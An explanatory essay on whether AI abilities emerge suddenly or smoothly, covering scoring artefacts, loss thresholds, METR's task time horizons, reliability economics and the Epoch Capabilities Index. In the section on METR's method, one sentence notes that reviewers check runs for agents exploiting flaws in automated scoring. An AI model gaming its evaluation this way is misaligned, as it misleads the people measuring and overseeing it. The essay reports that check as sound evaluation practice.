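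"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" examined how researchers had scored the published jumps, because most of the models with reported jumps could not be rerun. BIG-Bench used 39 main scoring methods, and two of them, exact matching and all-or-nothing multiple-choice marking, accounted for more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities. For LaMDA, whose outputs were available, the jumps in multiple-choice marks disappeared under the Brier score, which uses the probabilities the model gives to all the options.

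The group also created jumps on purpose. Small networks that reconstruct photographs improved steadily as they grew, but the number of successful reconstructions jumped when the group defined success as an error below a chosen level. BIG-Bench includes more than 200 tasks, dozens of scoring methods and about ten families of models, so some apparent jumps could also be due to chance.

These results undermine many of the published examples, but they do not show that every ability grows smoothly. Schaeffer and colleagues say that language models might still have emergent abilities. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still describes the sudden appearance of such abilities as contested.

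### Why a jump caused by scoring can still matter

A jump in ability matters to someone who needs a completely correct answer, even if the scoring method explains the jump. People often overlook this and treat the scoring explanation as if it showed that nothing important had happened. If a payment system gets one digit of an account number wrong, the account number is wrong even though the other digits are right. In an essay on the dispute, Niroula argues that success on most problems people care about, from adding numbers to diagnosing disease from scans, depends non-linearly on token errors in this way.

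As with the bookkeeping firm, the value of an improvement depends heavily on the cost of checking and repairs. Suppose a model's accuracy per step rises from 95% to 99% on a 20-step job. One firm has a clerk who reviews every job anyway, and each correction costs $5. Its average repair bill falls from $5 to $1 a job, a useful but unremarkable saving. Another firm wants to send the work straight to customers and can tolerate one faulty job in five. The same improvement makes the model good enough for this firm, because the share of jobs without errors rises from 36% to 82%.

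A smooth underlying measure is still useful for forecasting. Someone who knew how quickly p was rising and how many steps a job needed could estimate when models would become usable for it. Wei and colleagues found that loss on six of their BIG-Bench tasks was already improving in small models whose scores hadn't risen, but they couldn't predict from this at what scale the scores would rise. Later work has tried to do so by predicting task scores from small models.

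### Abilities that appear below a threshold of loss

The way tests are scored doesn't seem to explain every threshold. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), Du, Zeng and colleagues trained more than 30 models, with 300 million to 32 billion parameters, on the same mixture of English and Chinese text. They compared scores on twelve tests with each model's loss rather than its size or compute. Models with the same loss got nearly the same scores whatever their size, so a small model trained on more text can match a larger one trained on less.

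On eight of the tests, scores rose steadily from the start as loss fell. The other four were two collections of exam questions, MMLU and C-Eval, and the English and Chinese versions of a set of school mathematics problems. On these, every model did no better than guessing until its loss fell to about 2.2, after which scores climbed.

Du and colleagues then rescored the two exam tests by the probability that the model gave to the correct option. This measure is continuous, but the threshold remained. They also tried the Brier score, which had removed LaMDA's jumps, and it improved before the threshold. But a Brier score can improve without any gain in knowledge. It is the sum, over all the options, of the squared difference between the model's probability and the truth, which is 1 for the correct option and 0 for the others. Lower is better. A model that always gives the first of four options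 100% averages 1.5 if the correct answers are evenly spread. If it learns to give every option 25%, its score improves to 0.75, although it still doesn't know which answer is right. Du and colleagues' models did no better than 0.75 until they crossed the threshold. A smoothly improving Brier score is therefore weak evidence that an ability was growing all along.

At the threshold, the score starts to rise without jumping. Extending the flat part of the curve would have produced a poor forecast, but the first scores above chance would have given some warning before the models became good at the tests.

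The cause of the bend is uncertain. Du and colleagues suggest that the four tests have a threshold because they are harder, since a reading test with a similar multiple-choice format had none. They did not apply the continuous measures to the mathematics problems. Other developers cannot assume that the threshold for their own models is a loss of 2.2, because the value depends on the training text and on how a model divides text into tokens. Du and colleagues also warn that there may be no further thresholds for larger models to cross.

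### When identical models turn out differently

Charts of emergent abilities usually show one training run for each model size. But a network's parameters start at random values, and its training examples usually come in random order. To examine how much this randomness matters, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, 2025) trained small networks to add, with 200 different random starts at each size. They trained the networks on numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers.

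At many sizes the networks split into two groups, one that had learned a method that worked on longer numbers and one that mostly failed. The share of successes rose fairly gradually as the networks grew, but the most common result jumped from failure to success.

Suppose the chance of success is 10%, 30%, 60% and 90% at four increasing model sizes. A researcher who trains one model of each size might well see two failures followed by two successes, and conclude that the ability appears at the third size. Another researcher could get a success at the second size and put the threshold there, and neither would see that the probability rose with each increase in size.

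Zhao and colleagues also found a real threshold, but at a smaller size. When they varied the number of layers, no network with fewer than three learned the general method. Some networks with three layers did, but it took well over three layers for most runs to succeed. The minimum size for learning an ability can therefore be much smaller than the size at which it seems to emerge.

They found the same split in Alibaba's language model Qwen2.5. They reset its final layers and retrained it 80 times on a mixture of news text and 10% MMLU questions. With half a billion parameters, some retrained models scored near zero because they could not answer in the required format, while others scored 25% or more, at least as good as guessing. With 1.5 billion parameters, all of them scored around chance or better. The smaller models also fell into two groups when measured by their loss on the questions,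 so pass-or-fail scoring had not created the split. Their loss on the training text as a whole showed no such split.

This experiment is better evidence about how models learn to answer multiple-choice questions than about how they acquire knowledge, and retraining a partly reset model is only a substitute for training one from scratch. But repeating the largest training runs dozens of times would be far too expensive, so researchers can study this kind of luck in small models instead.

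### Sudden learning during training

Luck also affects when a model learns something. Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, studied Pythia, a family of open models whose developers had saved copies throughout training. They used models of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, each trained from ten random starts. In one task, the model saw a string of characters, then the same string without its last character, and had to supply the missing character.

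The researchers tracked the probability that the model gave to the correct token. It stayed very small and then rose sharply between one saved copy of the model and the next, typically 1,000 training steps apart, which means the model did not learn the task gradually. The timing of the jump varied from one random start to another, and some of the smaller models never learned the task. All twenty models in the two largest sizes learned it, and larger models learned it earlier on average. Every training step uses compute, so these were also jumps relative to compute.

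Baherwani and colleagues then tested what had changed inside the models. These models contain attention heads, which control how much the model draws on each earlier token as it processes the current one. The researchers ran the last copy saved before a jump with attention patterns from the first copy saved after it, changing nothing else. They first replaced the patterns one head at a time to find the 16 heads that most increased the probability of the correct answer. When they replaced the patterns of all 16 together, the earlier copy recovered most of the later copy's performance.

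So the earlier copy of the model already had most of what it needed, but it wasn't using the right parts of the text. In the string task, one important attention head attended to the previous token and another to the token to be copied, and the model needed both. That may partly explain why the ability appeared suddenly, since learning one pattern without the other would have helped little. The researchers found similar jumps in three other simple tasks, including continuing a numbered list.

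Experiments on artificial data showed why such patterns are hard to find. Networks had to predict the next state of a row of cells, where each cell depended on a few neighbouring cells in the previous state. The longer the row, the longer the networks went without making progress. With 512 cells, no network had made progress after 10,000 training steps. When the researchers steered the networks' attention towards the relevant cells, the networks began to learn after about 100 steps.

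*Quiet Feature Learning in Algorithmic Tasks* (2025) found that networks slowly built up useful internal features before abruptly mastering a task. Someone who knew which features to look for might therefore have some warning that a network was about to master a task before its test scores improved.

Baherwani and colleagues studied only elementary tasks and models with fewer than a billion parameters, so sophisticated abilities in much larger models may develop differently. They found that performance on different examples of the same task jumped at different times. Average performance over many examples would therefore rise more smoothly than performance on any one of them.

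### How sudden gains can add up to a smooth curve

*The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) applies this kind of averaging to everything a model learns. It proposes that a network's knowledge consists of separate units, called quanta, each of which the network has either learned or not. The network learns the most frequently useful quanta first. How often each quantum is useful follows a power law, so a few are useful all the time and a vast number only rarely.

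In the main worked example, the kth skill is needed with a frequency proportional to k^(−1.4), so the tenth skill is needed about one twenty-fifth as often as the first. If each skill improves the predictions that rely on it by the same amount, the removable loss left after learning n skills is proportional to n^(−0.4). Learning ten times as many skills cuts this loss to about 40% of its previous value. If every skill also takes up the same number of parameters, the loss follows the same power law in model size, so it falls smoothly as models grow even though each skill is gained suddenly.

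Michaud and colleagues tested the idea on an artificial set of 500 puzzles. In each puzzle, a network had to determine whether three particular positions in a string of 100 zeros and ones contained an odd number of ones. Some puzzles came up much more often than others. Networks made little progress on a puzzle until they were large enough or had trained on enough data, and then they solved it, but the average loss over all the puzzles fell smoothly.

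The evidence from real language is less clear. In the Pythia models, the loss on some tokens dropped suddenly at one model size, but the loss on most tokens improved at several sizes. Michaud and colleagues suggest that most predictions draw on several skills at once. This is plausible, but it makes the theory hard to refute, because any gradual curve could be the sum of many hidden jumps. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) notes that the theory accurately predicts the effect of model size but usually underestimates how fast loss falls with more training steps. It proposes an alternative in which models learn skills one after another, like falling dominoes. Baherwani and colleagues' results support the basic idea, because the models abruptly learned to continue a numbered list, one of the skills Michaud and colleagues had identified.

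If the theory is broadly right, single skills can jump even when the average improves smoothly, so a jump in one skill is poor evidence that general intelligence has jumped. On a test that covers 1,000 skills equally, a model that suddenly masters one of them gains only a tenth of a percentage point. Broad measures such as the Epoch Capabilities Index should therefore rise more smoothly than most of their components.

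That holds only if models acquire the skills at different times. If 200 of the 1,000 skills depended on the same missing component, the score would rise by 20 points when a model acquired it. There is a small-scale precedent in earlier work cited by Baherwani and colleagues. Models' ability to learn from examples in a prompt, which many tasks draw on, improved abruptly as the models acquired a particular kind of copying head.

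Economic usefulness can diverge from loss because loss weights skills by how often they help to predict text, not by what anyone would pay for them. Recognising an unusual clause in a shipping contract might barely affect average loss, yet be the last skill a model needs before an insurer can use it for claims. To that insurer, the model would seem to become useful suddenly. Thousands of employers would reach such points at different times, so total usefulness could still rise smoothly unless many of them were waiting for the same skill.

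## How long a software task AI agents can finish

An AI agent is a language model that works through many steps with tools such as a code editor or a web browser. Even a small error rate at each step compounds, so the length of task an agent can finish depends heavily on how often it makes mistakes. Model Evaluation & Threat Research (METR), a non-profit research group, tracks this length in a widely shared chart of AI progress. The length has grown exponentially and fairly smoothly since 2019. But METR's headline figure is the length of task an agent completes only half the time, and many employers need much higher success rates.

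### How METR estimates a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced the method with 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The easiest, such as choosing which of four files is a shell script, take a person a few seconds. One nine-minute task is to fix a bug in the input files for a molecular simulation, and one eight-hour task is to speed up a program that tests trading strategies. The longest task takes about 30 hours.

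METR first pays skilled professionals to attempt the tasks and times them, generally giving them the same instructions as the agents. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts, so if one person finishes in an hour and another in four, the task counts as two hours long. The 2025 study used more than 800 human attempts, which took 2,529 hours in total.

Each agent then attempts the same tasks, with six independent runs at each, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. A program scores the results, and reviewers check suspicious runs for signs that the agent exploited a flaw in the scoring.

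Finally, METR fits a success–duration curve for each agent, which shows how its success rate falls as tasks get longer for people. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, give the formula as

log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β × log₂(t)

where p is the chance of success and t is the human time. The left-hand side is the log-odds, which is zero when p is 50% and 1.39 when p is 80%. The constant α reflects the agent's ability, and β is the amount of log-odds the agent loses each time the task doubles in length. The agent's 50% time horizon is the length at which its curve crosses 50%, and its 80% horizon is the shorter length at which the curve crosses 80%.

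An agent with a 50% horizon of two hours and a β of 0.6 has an 80% horizon of about 24 minutes. Its log-odds of success rise by 0.6 each time the task halves in length, so it takes about 2.3 halvings to go from 50% to 80%. Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were roughly a fifth as long as 50% horizons, which implies a β of about 0.6 for real agents.

The horizon measures the difficulty of a task, and an agent usually finishes the tasks it can do several times faster than a person would. An agent's success rate can also vary widely among tasks near its 50% horizon. OpenAI's GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

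The people METR timed were also new to the code. Kwa and colleagues found that outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to resolve a few real issues in METR's own software as the staff who maintained it. A job that takes a newcomer two hours might therefore take an experienced employee between 7 and 24 minutes. The agents' results on these issues matched their time horizons only when the researchers measured task length by the contractors' times.

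### How fast the horizon is growing

The 2025 study tested 13 models released since 2019 and found that the 50% horizon had doubled about every seven months. The best model at the time, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a horizon of around 50 minutes. Kwa and colleagues attributed the progress mainly to models becoming more reliable, adapting better to mistakes, and improving at reasoning and tool use. If the trend continued, agents would reach a horizon of one working month (167 hours) between late 2028 and early 2031.

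In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* expanded the set to 228 tasks and raised the number that take eight hours or more from 14 to 31. The overall trend hardly changed, but recent progress looked faster.

| Models released | Doubling time, original tasks | Doubling time, Time Horizon 1.1 | Growth per year at the newer rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 197 days | 3.6-fold |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 6.9-fold |
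| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17-fold |

The newer figure for the whole period reuses the old estimates for the earliest models. The doubling time since 2023 is about a fifth shorter on the new tasks because the estimates for older models fell and those for recent models rose. GPT-4's horizon fell by 35% or 57%, depending on the version, while GPT-5's rose by 55%. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty.

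The starting year matters even more than the choice of tasks. Over two years, the horizon would grow about 13-fold at the rate since 2019 and about 300-fold at the rate since 2024. *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* fitted four differently shaped trends to the data and found that they matched the past equally well but gave very different forecasts.

The exponential growth doesn't seem to come from METR's choice of curve for relating success to task duration. In the discussion of *How to game the METR plot*, one participant pointed out that many other curves lead to the same exponential trend. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) found broadly similar growth in areas outside software, including self-driving and the use of ordinary computer programs, although METR considered the result for any one benchmark noisy. The horizons differ greatly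 between areas, and METR expects them to range over several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work.

METR plots horizons against release dates rather than training compute, so none of these growth rates is a scaling law. Over the same years, developers used more training compute, improved their training methods and let models do more calculations while working. The chart combines these effects, so we can't use it to estimate how much the horizon would grow if a developer increased training compute tenfold and changed nothing else.

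The same multiple also doesn't always represent the same improvement. Nguyen and Fithian replaced METR's straight line with a flexible curve and found that tasks that take humans about 30 minutes are barely harder for AI than tasks that take about 2 minutes. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. Within the 2-to-30-minute range, a small gain in ability could produce a large jump in a model's horizon. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute the exponential trend, however.

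### Errors in the human times

METR treats the human time for each task as exact, although it may come from only a few people. Nguyen and Fithian report that METR had no usable measurement for 29% of the tasks and used an expert's estimate instead. METR also leaves out the people who tried a task and failed.

In November 2026, the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler recalculated the results to allow for these problems (*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*). Including the uncertainty in the human times widened the intervals around the horizons by 14%, and accounting for failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28–47%. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would multiply or divide the horizons by 2.3. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

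The doubling time is more robust because it doesn't change if every task's length is wrong by the same factor. If every task takes people twice as long as METR believes, every agent's horizon doubles and the growth rate stays the same. The growth rate would change only if the error differed between short tasks and long ones. For instance, METR might have had stronger people attempt the harder tasks, which would make those tasks look shorter than they are and progress look slower. ErnestScribbler could not test this and asked METR for the data.

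The chart is therefore more reliable evidence of how fast agents are improving than of whether a particular model can do, say, five-hour tasks. An employer deciding whether to buy a model needs to know how long a task it can finish.

### Why the newest models are hard to measure

METR's tasks are barely long enough to measure the best models. Of the 31 tasks in Time Horizon 1.1 that take people eight hours or more, METR had timed people on only five and estimated how long the others take. It estimated the time horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 at 5 hours 20 minutes, with a 95% interval from under three hours to just over twelve. On the original tasks, the upper end had been above 21 hours.

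Claude Opus 4.6 followed two and a half months later, with an estimated horizon of about 12 hours (interval 5.3 to 66 hours). In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) didn't take the exact figure literally. Of 19 software engineering tasks that METR thought would take people more than eight hours, the model solved 14 at least some of the time and four reliably. Cotra, who took part in the debate with Yudkowsky and Christiano and now works at METR, had predicted in January that the best horizon at the end of 2026 would be about 24 hours. By March she expected more than 100 hours, if anyone could measure it.

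Because there are so few difficult tasks, small statistical choices can noticeably change the estimates. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that correcting one mistake in the fitting lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%, while those of earlier models changed less. In May, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to the chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

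The step from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 was a small jump when measured in years of earlier progress, though it looked dramatic. If the horizon doubles every 131 days, going from about five hours to 12 takes around 165 days. Opus 4.6 came out about 76 days after Opus 4.5, so it was roughly three months ahead of the trend. Even a horizon of 66 hours, the top of its interval, would have put it only a little over a year ahead.

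The trend is so fast that the horizon would have to grow more than 200-million-fold at once to meet AI Impacts' ten-year threshold for a substantial jump. An overnight leap from one-hour tasks to tasks that take a person a full working year, or about 2,000 hours, would amount to less than four years of progress. That would be an enormous change in capability, but it would still fall short of the threshold, which was designed for slower technologies.

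Cotra suggests that usefulness could rise faster than the horizon once tasks become very long, because longer tasks are easier to divide. Debugging one failing test is hard to split among several workers, since each step depends on the last. A month-long project is easier to split, and people routinely divide projects that take years. If long projects can always be divided, agents that reliably complete 80-hour tasks could make progress on projects of any size, with some agents managing others. Cotra doubts this would fully work, since dividing up a six-month project well enough might itself take two months. But she thinks it might work for a surprisingly large class of software projects.

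### Tasks that need judgement

METR's tasks have clear instructions and a program that can score the result. Much real work has neither. Kwa and colleagues rated their longer tasks on 16 features that make work "messy", such as novelty or a changing environment, and found that agents did worse on messier tasks of the same length. But performance improved at a similar rate on the more and less messy tasks. In later work, METR found that agents also did substantially worse when it judged their work as a whole instead of scoring it automatically.

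In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (November 2026), Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues presented new results for capabilities that matter for AI research and concluded that these were also getting harder to measure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the update added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Some capabilities were still improving exponentially, but the models were weaker at work that required judgement than at coding.

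One of the new tasks was to design tests of AI systems for METR's researchers to use, and METR's staff did not consider any of the models' designs useful. In another, the models were worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. But METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing tests, up from "clearly below the bar" for models a year earlier.

One likely reason for the gap is that developers can train a model by rewarding correct answers, which is easier when a computer can check them. A program can run the code a model writes, but nobody can quickly verify that the model has chosen a good research direction. Matt Putz, one of the update's contributors, expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish. OpenAI has reported a similar gap between METR's original tasks and work set by its own employees. A long horizon on METR's tasks is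 therefore good evidence that an agent can do well-specified software work, but weaker evidence about jobs where much of the difficulty is deciding what to do.

### How reliability shortens the horizon

*Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (Ord, 2025) proposes a simple way to work out an agent's horizon at any level of reliability. It assumes that the agent is equally likely to fail in each minute of the task, measured by how long the task would take a person. Forethought's web version compares this to radioactive decay, in which an atom has the same chance of decaying at any moment. The assumption makes sense if a task is a series of steps and an error at any step ruins the result.

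If H is the agent's 50% horizon, its chance of completing a task of length t is then

p = 2^(−t/H)

An agent has a 50% chance of finishing a task as long as its 50% horizon, H, and a 25% chance of finishing one twice as long. The longest task it can finish 80% of the time (its 80% horizon) is log₂(1/0.8) × H ≈ 0.32H, and its 99% horizon is log₂(1/0.99) × H ≈ 0.0145H. An agent with a 50% horizon of ten hours would have an 80% horizon of 3 hours 13 minutes and a 99% horizon of less than nine minutes.

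Ord found that this constant-failure-rate model fitted METR's 2025 data well. But the measured 80% horizons were only about 0.2 times as long as the 50% horizons, below the predicted 0.32. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) quotes METR's figures for GPT-5 as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%, a ratio of 0.18. A constant failure rate would have given GPT-5 an 80% horizon of 44 minutes.

*Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, Ord's reanalysis with a more flexible formula, concludes that the failure rate probably falls as a task continues rather than staying constant. If so, agents would do better than his first model predicted on tasks longer than their 50% horizon, and worse on shorter ones. The table compares his first model with a curve of the kind METR fits, using a β of 0.6 for the curve.

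| Agent's 50% horizon compared with the length of the task | Success with a constant failure rate | Success on a METR-type curve |
|---|---|---|
| A quarter as long | 6% | 23% |
| Half as long | 25% | 35% |
| The same | 50% | 50% |
| 2 times as long | 71% | 65% |
| 4 times as long | 84% | 77% |
| 16 times as long | 96% | 92% |
| 64 times as long | 99% | 97% |

The failure rate could fall because some tasks suit an agent better than others, even if the agent doesn't become more careful as it works. Suppose that half of all tasks suit an agent well and have a half-life of four hours, while the other half suit it badly and have a half-life of 15 minutes. Within each group, the failure rate is constant. Across both groups, the agent's success rate falls from 100% to 73% over the first 15 minutes of task length, but only from 25% to 24% between four hours and four and a quarter, because almost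 all its successes at that length come from the tasks that suit it. GPT-5 completed many tasks either every time or never, which suggests that differences of this kind are large.

METR's curves also compare different tasks rather than following an agent through a single one. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026), which reanalyses individual runs from METR's data, points out that a long task may not start out like a short one. If an eight-hour task is harder from its first minute, we can learn little from the agent's lower success rate about whether it tends to fail early or late.

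The measured 80% horizons may also be unreliable. METR's *Time horizon limitations* (2026) explains that the fitted curve has only two parameters, so the 80% horizon isn't a fully independent measurement. If an agent gets better at very hard tasks and stays the same on easy ones, the curve flattens, and the 80% horizon can fall even though the agent hasn't become worse at anything. *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* argues that METR's 80% horizons are wrong by an order of magnitude.

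METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon. Measuring one would require many more very short tasks, and a few faulty tasks could spoil the result. If one task in a hundred were impossible because of a scoring bug, even a perfect agent would score only 99%. On the METR-type curve with a β of 0.6, the 99% horizon would be about 1/200 of the 50% horizon, compared with 1/69 under a constant failure rate. For an agent with a ten-hour 50% horizon, that works out to about three minutes on the METR-type curve and almost nine under a constant failure rate. Both figures are estimates from assumed curves, so employers who need 99% reliability can't tell from METR's chart how long a task an agent can handle.

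People fail at long tasks too, so requiring a fixed success rate such as 80% may hold an agent to a higher standard than the person it would replace. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* instead estimates the length of the longest tasks on which an agent is more reliable than the people METR tested. This length doubled every 1.9 months, compared with 6.8 months for the 50% horizon over the same period. The estimate is very uncertain, partly because the success rates of people and agents may both fall gradually as tasks get longer. The two curves would then cross at a shallow angle, and a small improvement in the agent would move the crossing point a long way. If an agent became more reliable than people at every length, the measure would be infinite, even if the agent had improved only slightly.

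### When an agent becomes worth using

Suppose a correct result is worth $100 to a firm and a failure that nobody catches costs it $400. Running the agent costs $5. For another $30, a person can review the result and catch every failure, and the firm then throws the bad result away. If the agent succeeds with probability p, the firm's average gain per job is

with review: 100p − 35

without review: 100p − 400(1 − p) − 5 = 500p − 405

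The agent is worth using with review once its success rate passes 35%. Without review, the firm would start to make money at 81%, but at that rate it would make more by continuing to review. Skipping the review saves $30 on every job and costs $400 on every failure, so it is the better choice only if fewer than 7.5% of jobs fail, which means a success rate above 92.5%.

| Success rate | Gain per job with review | Gain per job without review | Firm's best choice |
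|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | −$5 | −$255 | Don't use the agent |
| 50% | $15 | −$155 | Review every result |
| 90% | $55 | $45 | Review every result |
| 92.5% | $57.50 | $57.50 | Either |
| 95% | $60 | $70 | Skip the review |
| 99% | $64 | $90 | Skip the review |

The firm's gain never jumps, but it grows faster past each of two thresholds. It stays at zero until the success rate reaches 35%, then rises by $1 per job for each percentage point up to 92.5%, and by $5 per job for each point above that.

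The firm's gain rises steadily with the agent's success rate, but the amount of human work jumps twice. Suppose the firm has 1,000 of these jobs a month, which it would leave undone without the agent, and each review takes half an hour. When the success rate is just below 35%, the firm needs no reviewers. Just above 35%, it needs 500 hours of review a month, enough work for about three full-time employees. When the success rate goes from 92% to 93%, the firm no longer needs reviewers, although its gain rises by only $3 a job, from $57 to $60.

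The steepness of METR's curve gives a rough idea of how quickly agents could pass through these stages. With a steepness (β) of 0.6, an agent's success rate on tasks of a given length rises from one-third to two-thirds when its horizon doubles 2.3 times. At 131 days per doubling, that takes about ten months. Going from 20% to 80% takes 4.6 doublings, or about 20 months.

If the firm's jobs each take a person one hour, the agent reaches 35% success when its 50% horizon is about half an hour, and 92.5% when its horizon is about 18 hours. These horizons are 5.2 doublings apart, so the firm would need reviewers for a little under two years. Under a constant failure rate, the horizons would be 40 minutes and nine hours, and the firm would need reviewers for about 16 months. This assumes the firm's jobs are as clearly specified as METR's tasks. If they were messier, the agent would probably reach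 both thresholds later.

Agents could improve at a particular kind of job much faster than METR's curve suggests, because the curve averages over tasks that agents master at different times. If a firm's jobs all resemble one another, agents' success rate on them might go from near zero to near 100% within one or two new models. The firm might also wait years for that improvement while agents master other tasks of the same length.

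For that reason, the firm would have to test the agent on the firm's own work, and a small test wouldn't be enough. If an agent's true success rate is 92.5%, a trial of 100 jobs will often give a result between 90% and 95%. A firm that stopped reviewing because it measured 95%, when the true rate was 85%, would gain $20 a job instead of the $50 it could have gained by reviewing. Many firms would therefore keep their reviewers until the agent had been well above the threshold for some time, and then let them go without any recent improvement in the agent.

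## The break in the trend when reasoning models arrived

METR's time horizons have grown faster since 2024, but they mostly cover software tasks. To find out whether AI progress in general has sped up, researchers need a measure that covers many kinds of tasks and still works once models score near the maximum on older tests. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is the best-known attempt. It shows faster progress from around the time of the first reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. OpenAI released the first two, o1-preview and o1-mini, in September 2024.

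### How many benchmarks become one number

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, developed the method behind the ECI, which puts benchmarks of different difficulty on one scale. It resembles item response theory, which examiners use to compare students who sat different papers. The formula is

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is its slope, or how sharply it separates models near that level of difficulty. A model scores 50% when C equals D. The log-odds of a correct answer are α(C − D), so METR's success–duration curve has the same form, with the logarithm of a task's length as its difficulty.

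Two tests can be compared even if no model has taken both, as long as overlapping results link them. Suppose three tests each have a slope of 0.1. An old model scores 88% on the easy test and 50% on the medium one. A new model scores 88% on the medium test and 50% on the hard one. A score of 88% corresponds to log-odds of about 2, which at this slope is 20 points of capability. The new model is therefore 20 points better than the old one, and the hard test is 40 points harder than the easy one. Ho and colleagues did this for 179 models and 38 benchmarks at once by finding the values that best fitted 1,324 scores.

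A test's slope affects how sudden progress on it looks. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives a slope of 0.08 for WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, and 0.21 for the puzzle test ARC-AGI. Going from 20% to 80% takes about 35 ECI points on WeirdML and 13 on ARC-AGI. If the index rose by 14 points a year, that would take two and a half years on WeirdML and eleven months on ARC-AGI.

The scale has no natural zero or unit, so Epoch AI fixes it by setting Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 at 150, much as the freezing and boiling points of water fix the Celsius scale. We can compare the sizes of two gains, but we can't say that one model is 15% more capable than another. The comparison of gains also depends on the formula, since a different curve could stretch one part of the scale and make a steady trend seem to speed up or slow down. However, the calculation doesn't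 use release dates or compute, so it doesn't force the scores to rise in a straight line.

### What the number leaves out

A model's score on a single index predicts its benchmark results fairly well. For benchmarks with more than 25 scores, the index accounted for 71% of the variation in results on average. It also accounted for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of METR's time horizons, so a fixed gain in the index multiplies the time horizon by a roughly constant factor.

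The remaining variation partly reflects what each developer concentrates on. Ho and colleagues found that several Claude models did better than predicted on a coding benchmark and worse than predicted on GeoBench, which uses images, while Google's Gemini models did better than predicted on GeoBench. A separate analysis of much the same data found a second dimension, strong coding with weak vision and mathematics, which its author called "Claudiness".

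The index also depends on which benchmarks it includes. The collection leans towards mathematics and reasoning, and splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would make it count double. The index doesn't include speed or price, so a model could gain ten points and become too expensive for the bookkeeping firm in the first section.

### Epoch AI's test for an acceleration

Ho and colleagues also looked for a change in how fast the frontier, meaning the best score achieved so far, was rising. They fitted two straight lines joined at a break. The best fit put the break in April 2024, when the pace rose from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year on their original scale, which gives GPT-5 a score of 2.65 instead of 150. But when they ran the method on artificial data with no acceleration, it wrongly found one 38% of the time.

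Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), published in April, describes a more demanding test. It uses four measures:

- the ECI, extended back to March 2022
- the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon
- an index of several mathematics benchmarks, built with the same kind of formula
- a similar index for the second version of WeirdML

Epoch AI fitted eight curves to each. The simplest was one straight line. Another used two unconnected lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, which allows both a jump and a change in the rate of growth. A third was either one line or two joined at a break, depending on the data. The other five bend upwards smoothly, ranging from a line with a slight logarithmic bend to a hyperbola that reaches infinity on a specific date.

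A flexible curve can always fit past data better than a rigid one, so Epoch AI judged the curves by how well they predicted later models. It fitted each curve to the early data, measured the errors on later models, then added one more observation and repeated the process. It had decided in advance that the main criterion would be errors over the following six months. It also prepared four versions of the data, including one with only major numbered releases, and checked whether removing a single observation or a short stretch of data would change which curve predicted best.

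Progress had clearly sped up on the first three measures. The two separate lines did best across them, with a one-off jump for reasoning models followed by progress two to three times as fast as that of other models. Several smoothly accelerating curves did nearly as well on individual measures, so the test is stronger evidence of an acceleration than of a break.

These measures are less independent than they look. The ECI's benchmarks include some of the same mathematics tests, and ECI scores closely track METR's time horizons. Also, nobody could have used the two-line curve in August 2024 to forecast the jump, because there were no reasoning models to fit the second line to.

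WeirdML showed no acceleration, and one straight line predicted its results best. Epoch AI suggests that developers haven't trained models for the benchmark's conditions, which allow only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. But the index covers only about a year before reasoning models arrived, so the analysis could have missed a change.

### How large the jump was

Published scores suggest that the jump was equal to roughly nine months of progress at the earlier pace. On the original scale, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 1.81 in June 2024, and o1-mini scored 2.16 less than three months later. At the pace before April 2024, that gain of 0.35 would have taken a year instead of just under three months.

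The estimate from the ECI is similar. Epoch AI scores o1-mini at 136.6 and estimates that non-reasoning models improved by 6 points a year. If the scale fixes the June version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130, o1-mini was about ten and a half months ahead of the trend. The full o1 model, released that December, was ten months ahead on the original scale and 19 months ahead on the ECI, though the faster trend had begun to contribute by then.

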